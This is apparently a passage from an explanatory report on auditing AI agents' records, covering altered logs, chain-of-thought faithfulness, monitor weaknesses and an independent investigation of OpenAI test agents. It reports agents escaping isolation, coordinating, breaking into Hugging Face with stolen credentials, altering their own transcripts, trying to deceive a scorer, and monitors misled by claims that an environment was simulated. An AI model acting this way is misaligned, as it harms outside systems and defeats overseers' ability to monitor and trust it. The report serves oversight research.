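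Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 logs, then asked three AI models and a panel of people whether anyone had altered the logs they read. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones. The panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

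A second record, written outside the scaffold, worked much better. The researchers logged all traffic between the scaffold and the model, every process the scaffold started and every file it changed, and compared this record with the scaffold's log. Items found only in the outside record suggested omissions, and items found only in the scaffold's log suggested inventions or rewrites. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them. The outside record needs about as much storage as the logs it checks, but the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much because it kept repeated copies of some files.

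The second record can also show whether the log matches what the computer did. In one test, the scaffold changed 11 failed software test results to "passed" before they reached the model or the log of model traffic. The computer had separately recorded the test program's exit codes, numbers that indicate success or failure, and these exposed all 11 changes. In the refund case, the payment company's records serve the same purpose because they show whether money moved, regardless of what the scaffold told the model.

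An operator could falsify the second record too. To check for this in one set of runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside record exactly. The shop's assessor could ask for the same copies if the developer still had them. The experiments used five scaffolds and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work over thirty days of email.

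### Estimating how much is missing

Financial auditors trace payments from a bank's records into a company's books to find missing entries, and from the books to the bank's records to find invented ones. An assessor can check an agent's records in the same way against any record that neither the agent nor its operator wrote.

| Outside record | Who keeps it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Payment company | Refunds missing from the log |
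| Outgoing mail | Email provider | Messages missing from the transcripts |
| Tokens billed | Model developer | The total volume of missing model calls |
| Network connections | Hosting company | Use of services that the log doesn't mention |

Suppose the payment company lists 1,200 refunds from the shop's agent over thirty days. Its transaction numbers differ from the scaffold's, so the assessor has to match the refunds by hand. She draws 200 of the 1,200 at random and finds 194 of them in the scaffold's log. Her best estimate is that the log contains 97% of the refunds. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for that share:

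( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 0.97, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%, so the log is probably missing between 17 and 77 of the 1,200 refunds. If she had found all 200, up to about 18 refunds (1.5%) could still be missing.

She should then look at each of the six missing refunds. If they all happened within the same hour, the logging software probably failed. If they were all just above the 200-euro limit, somebody may have removed them. For a single disputed refund, she should skip the sample and check the payment company's record of it.

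A bill gives only a total, but it is easy to check against the transcripts. If the developer charged for 61.0 million tokens and the transcripts account for 58.2 million, 4.6% of the billed tokens are missing. Failed requests that the scaffold sent again might explain some of them.

An assessor can compare two outside records to estimate roughly how much both missed. Suppose the email provider lists 900 messages from the agent, the network record shows 800, and 780 appear in both. The network record then includes 780/900, or 86.7%, of the messages the provider listed. If it includes the same share of all messages, there were 800/0.867 ≈ 923 in total. The two records together contain 920, so about three messages appear in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The method assumes that a message missing from one record is no more or less likely to be missing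 from the other, and it would fail if the agent had used a mailbox and a connection that neither record covered.

The conclusions an assessor can draw from incomplete records depend on the claim being checked. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. One email without an approval disproves this, provided the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record of all the emails and an approval for each. If the firm has lost the approvals for one hour, the auditor should judge an email from that hour "undecidable" and name the missing record.

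In another part of the case, the firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The log may have dropped one, or an employee may have used the same account. Zhao treats this as undecidable too until another record shows who sent the fourth email. In the case of the shop's customer, finding the promise in the email provider's records would show that the shop's account sent it, but failing to find it in the scaffold's log would prove very little.

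### Checking which program and which model ran

The platform company could also show that it used a trustworthy recording program. In remote attestation, a processor loads a program into a protected area, computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The assessor sends a random number for the processor to include in its signed reply, so the company can't reuse an old reply. She then compares the hash with that of the published program. If they match, she doesn't have to rely on the company's statement that it left the program unmodified.

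Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the component through which an agent calls its tools, but leave it to future work. Somebody might steal an attestation key, or information might leak out of the protected area. Attestation also covers only the program inside that area, so a payment made by another route would be missing from the log. The company must set up attestation before the run, because an assessor can't add it later to the records from day 12.

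An assessor may also want to check whether the stated model produced a particular output, such as a single email. The statistical tests described earlier can't show this because they compare many answers. *EigenAI* (2026) reruns the model and checks that the output matches exactly. If the model, chip type, prompt, seed and generation settings are the same, an honest rerun must give an identical output. The provider must have switched on reproducible computation before the original run and accepted the loss of speed mentioned earlier.

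Rerunning an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, but the assessor can rerun just a random sample. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, checking 100 random replies would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% chance of catching at least one of them. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method meant to verify outputs despite small numerical differences between runs, which would help with services that can't repeat an answer exactly.

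With a cryptographic proof, the assessor wouldn't have to rerun the model. In *Sable* (2026), the provider proves a statement that combines a commitment to the weights, the generation settings, the prompt, the output and a random number from the client. Several of these values determine the seed, so the provider can't try seeds until it gets an answer it likes. The statement also includes the rule for when the model stops writing. Without that rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still prove that the model had produced the words it kept. Such proofs are still a subject of research. They will probably continue to require more computation than spot checks because they must account for the model's whole calculation.

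All these methods check the step from input to output, but the input itself can be wrong. For order 4471, they could show that the model guessed "winter sale" from the text it received, but not that the scaffold had removed the field that would have corrected the guess.

### How far to believe a chain of thought

A complete and unaltered chain of thought can still mislead an assessor about why a model acted. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Claude incidents partly because the explanation relied too heavily on the model's statements.

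Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a model's written reasoning can differ from its computation. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra steps to reach its answer, but the words don't describe what those steps compute. It may also use its choice of words to encode information that a human reader would not notice. Researchers can test for the first by planting a hint and seeing whether the model mentions it, for the second by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, and for the third by rewording the reasoning and seeing whether the model does worse.

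The best-known figures come from a test with hints that Anthropic published in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

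These models are old, and the test may be too strict. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) also surveys evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single percentage applies everywhere.

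*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. A second model tried to predict the first model's answers, with and without seeing the first model's explanation of a related answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, a predictor that was right 70% of the time without explanations would be right about 80% of the time with them. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

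A model's written reasoning can be useful to an assessor even if it doesn't describe the whole computation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes it matters more whether a reader can use the text to identify particular behaviour. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to GPT-5's reasoning raised a monitoring model's detection rate for hidden side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. Monitors also caught that model very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

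In a more recent test, a monitor did worse when it could also read the reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, and two models from the same family may overlook the same problems. AISI, which ran the test, could not easily try a different monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Until there is better evidence, it seems wise for an assessor to form an opinion from the actions before reading the reasoning.

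Some newer models also have more control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI asked several models to change their chains of thought in specified ways. When the text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The test didn't measure how often the models do this unprompted. Google reported no such increase for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

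Models also depend less on written reasoning than they used to. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of the tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

Assessors still read a model's written reasoning because few other records describe its reasons in plain language. A written plan to break a rule is much stronger evidence of misconduct than harmless-looking reasoning is of good conduct. For example, suppose a model mentions a certain influence in 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and in 1% of the cases where it did not. If the assessor starts out thinking the influence is as likely as not, a mention raises its probability to 96% (0.25/0.26).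 If the model doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 43% (0.75/1.74).

Better disclosure would help assessors judge how much weight to give a particular model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman ask developers to report five indicators, including how readable the reasoning text is, how it performs on tests of faithfulness and how much it helps a monitor. They found that each indicator had been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that no company had reported all five. The companies also use different tests, so an assessor can't directly compare their results. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to the unsummarised reasoning, along with enough detail about a model's architecture to check whether it can do complex reasoning without writing it down.

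## What have investigators learned from the records of running agents?

In the summer of 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records of more than a thousand agents to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. Their investigation is a good test of outside assessment because they published the terms of their access and measured how much of the record was missing.

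The incident began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and some of these agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the attack reached Hugging Face's production systems and some private data. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

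### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs.

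METR had published a proposal for such investigations a day earlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Six of the agreement's seven questions resemble ones in that proposal. The agreement omitted three others: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

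The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The team's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, which paraphrases some of the others. The team also made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

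### The records and their gaps

The team worked with two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought. Each transcript covered one agent's run and was often many millions of tokens long.

The team could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not rerun the agents from edited transcripts, a method Anthropic used with its own models.

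Many transcripts also had gaps. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of a transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had found messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, in which agents had altered the recorded results of some of their own actions. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they note that successful tampering might leave no trace. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

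The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The team thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out. A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have shown whether they had.

### Rebuilding the timeline and finding the authors

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To work these out, the team looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for example from the date in a web server's reply. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If the agent learned the time at *t₁* and again *n* steps later at *t₂*, the estimated time of step *k* is

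*t* = *t₁* + (*k*/*n*)(*t₂* − *t₁*)

If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again 40 steps later at 14:20, the tenth step after the first reading would be assigned 14:05. To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and predicted each from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together, so a hidden one usually has others nearby.

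The team therefore asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions. The team had read ten of the times directly from the transcript, and these were correct to within seconds. It had estimated the other ten, and these were correct to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct the order of events over several days, but not to decide which of two agents had an idea first if they wrote it down a minute apart.

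To estimate how many agents were missing from the transcripts, the team drew 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the last one. Counting the probable matches, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.6% to 99.8% by the Wilson formula. The team concluded that the agents in its set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, which is a little more confident than this sample alone justifies. They estimated that the transcripts captured less of the activity, just over 90%, because of the resets and because some transcripts broke off early.

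This check could reveal missing transcripts but not missing message boards. The agents had also communicated in other places, though the team believed this was a small minority of the traffic.

### How a wider dataset changed the findings

The team received the 1,300 transcripts only on the third visit. Before then, it had a much smaller set that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in.

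| Visit | Transcripts | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Types of message and the agents' reasoning about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read which messages, the order of the main projects, and the altered records |

On 3 August, the team asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would take too long. The team then traced a sample of messages for the first time during its second visit. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the senders of only three in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the team's transcripts held roughly 30%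 of the agents' activity.

In its draft of 7 August, the team said it had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI invited the team back to work with a wider set of runs, which it had assembled with a simple search for any that had touched the message board. Wijk and colleagues don't say that the draft changed OpenAI's mind, but measuring how much activity they hadn't seen probably helped, because a company can dismiss a general complaint about incomplete data more easily than a figure it has confirmed itself.

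The team used the wider set to correct some basic mistakes. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which the team had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of two agents with the same task, the second of which took over the first one's notes. The second became a chief coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The team also discovered the altered records only on this visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the team had published on 7 August, its report would have left out both what PHASEONE was and the altered records.

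### What the transcripts established

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, though news reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. The team told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents then spent nearly all their effort on making their answers look legitimate.

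As far as the team could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents had obtained their answers, so they could have submitted them and passed. Someone reading the scorer's code would have seen that it had no such check, but couldn't have learned that hundreds of agents would spend days trying to deceive the scorer anyway. The transcripts and messages recorded the reason, which was a mistaken conclusion that the agents had drawn and passed on to each other.

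An AI reader labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest period. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The team had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The chains of thought also showed that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity it saw malicious and did not take part. Another objected to a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, although it had found the stolen passwords that the others were using. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

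Some agents gave up their own tasks to help others. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, and coordinators pressured those who hesitated. Nobody could have predicted this from a description of the test, which was designed to have isolated agents and no coordinators.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The team suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what, so it is unclear whether the agents would have gone on to cheat successfully. The team also could not measure how much the impossible tasks, the messages and the model's training each contributed, which would have required experiments with the main model.

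The origin of the cooperation is also unclear. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which erased the board's messages. The team saw only one transcript from before that date, in which agents were already leaving each other messages.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The outside team had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

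| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards | Mainly May to late July |
| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Altered records | At least 96 transcripts contain altered results | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see |
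| Causes in training | Outside the agreed questions | Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour |

The two explanations of the agents' motive differ partly in emphasis. OpenAI also mentions attempts to deceive the evaluator, and most of the 100 agents also showed an interest in solutions. But the outside team's explanation seems better, because OpenAI's doesn't easily explain why agents that could already generate the right answers worked so hard to find them. The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

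The disagreement about altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI may be referring to a different log from the transcripts it gave the team, or it may mean that the alterations were too minor to affect any grade. Wijk and colleagues say the altered results appear in the transcripts they read, and they suspect that a scorer would have used similar transcripts. OpenAI could settle this by naming the log it means and comparing it with the transcripts of the 96 runs.

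OpenAI could also draw on evidence that the outsiders did not have. Across many attempts, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from training and found that agents had increasingly looked for unintended ways around obstacles during one of the training runs behind the main model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour because the agent completed its task. These findings are plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but no outsider has been able to check them.

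Preliminary experiments also suggested that using the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents and the sample messages its staff had shown at a security conference. The report quotes a short message from May and gives an invented one as an illustration, while the outside team printed dozens of real messages.

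### The dispute over independence

Critics praised the team's work but objected to its terms, especially the narrow scope. OpenAI said that on 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run, and that on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The team did not investigate the company's response, although it fell within the agreed dates, because the seven questions concerned only the agents. The team also could not examine whether the agents had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that researchers later said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

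One critic argued that the team should have refused to take part without more records from before July, since the agents were already cooperating by then. Greenblatt replied that root causes had been outside the scope. That is accurate, but it doesn't answer the critic, who objected to the team accepting that scope.

Critics also considered the word "independent" misleading, because OpenAI could redact the report and controls whether METR gets access to its models, free credits and an invitation to investigate the next incident. They contrasted METR with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Some called for a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious AI incidents.

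Wijk and colleagues address part of this criticism in a footnote, writing that METR depends on good relations with companies and does not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders. They admit that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. But they stand by their substantive claims, and they note that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data than it had first planned.

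The published report contradicts OpenAI on two important points, so OpenAI evidently did not use its right to redact to remove every disagreement. METR also kept its access. It later reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But because of the footnote, readers can't know which sentences would have been harsher under other terms. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but poor evidence that OpenAI behaved well, because OpenAI chose which questions to leave out.

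### When only an AI can read the records

Even with unlimited access, three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If the average transcript was five million tokens long, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for each one. Reading them all would take 325,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work for one person.

The team instead used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 6.5 billion tokens once in about 16 minutes. The team used roughly $400,000 in free credits, or about $300 per transcript. They had the model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and write up what it found. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, so the team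 could check only a small part of them by hand.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

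The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the agent's actions.

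This was more worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the records, had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The team saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that they would have noticed. Critics asked whether the team could have used another company's model. That would have reduced the risk that the reader and the agents shared blind spots, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its unpublished chains of thought to a competitor.

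Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors. When the monitor reviewed the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible. After researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the run by Anthropic's internal research model, the chain of thought revealed what the model was doing, and the monitor flagged none of the actions themselves. It therefore seems best to have AI readers review each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and to have a person examine the cases where the results differ.

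Assessors can also correct an AI reader's counts if they measure its errors. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the reader flags. The true number is then roughly

true cases ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

When GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it flagged ten cases, of which three to six were real, a precision of 30% to 60%. For the altered transcripts, recall is the greater concern, because the team knows that the search missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board. If all 96 flagged transcripts were real cases but the search found only 80% of the real cases, the true number would be 120, or about 9% of the set.

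Precision is easy to measure, because a person needs to read only the flagged passages. To measure recall directly, someone would have to read whole transcripts, which would take 250 hours each. A faster method is to insert known violations into harmless transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method probably overestimates recall.

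### When "we found no others" carries weight

Recall matters most when a company reports that a search of its records found nothing more. Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident. This happened because the company, to save time, had used an AI agent to look for the tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them. The incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

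In the wider search, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic can't have examined those 9.2 million transcripts as thoroughly as the outside team examined OpenAI's. At $300 each, the review would have cost about $2.8 billion. Most were presumably much shorter than the transcripts in the Hugging Face case, but a search on this scale still has to be less thorough. False alarms also limit how sensitive an AI reader can be. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would spend more than 1,500 hours checking the 9,200 false alarms at ten minutes each.

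The Next Web observes that few other developers could run such a search, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A company that searches badly will therefore have less to report.

Such a search must start with a complete list of runs. Anthropic's first search failed because some transcripts were never on the list. The company should draw up the list from records kept for another purpose, such as the log of computing jobs, and state how many runs have only a partial transcript or none.

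The company should also say exactly what it was looking for. Anthropic's first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access. It could have missed an agent that had damaged only internal systems, so the result provides little evidence about incidents of that kind.

Most importantly, readers need an estimate of how much the search misses. In a search with two stages, the overall recall is the product of the two:

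*r* = *r₁* × *r₂*

Suppose the first stage keeps 95% of real incidents and the AI reader recognises 90% of those. The overall recall is then 85.5%, and the search misses about one incident in seven. If it has found *k* incidents, the expected number it has missed is roughly

*k*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The four incidents at Anthropic consisted of seven separate runs. If recall was 85.5%, about one more such run would still be undiscovered, and if it was 50%, about seven more would be.

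Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the second search had good recall. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic had also studied these incidents before it designed the second search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones.

The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts, and reading a random sample of them would hardly help rule out missed incidents. If people read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for more than 400,000 missed cases. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten were missed, they would have to read more than 100 million.

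Planted cases are a far more efficient way to test the search. If Anthropic hid 300 invented incidents among the transcripts and the search found them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search misses less than 1% of similar incidents. The planted cases should include difficult ones, such as a very long run with a single harmful action, a transcript that breaks off early, and an agent that repeatedly claims its target is simulated. Staff who did not design the search should write them, because the designers would tend to write cases that the search already looks for.

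A second search by other people, using another company's model, would be a further check. If each search finds incidents that the other missed, investigators can use the overlap to estimate how many both missed, as with the two sets of email records described earlier. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same kinds of incidents, which is likely if both use the same model to read the records.
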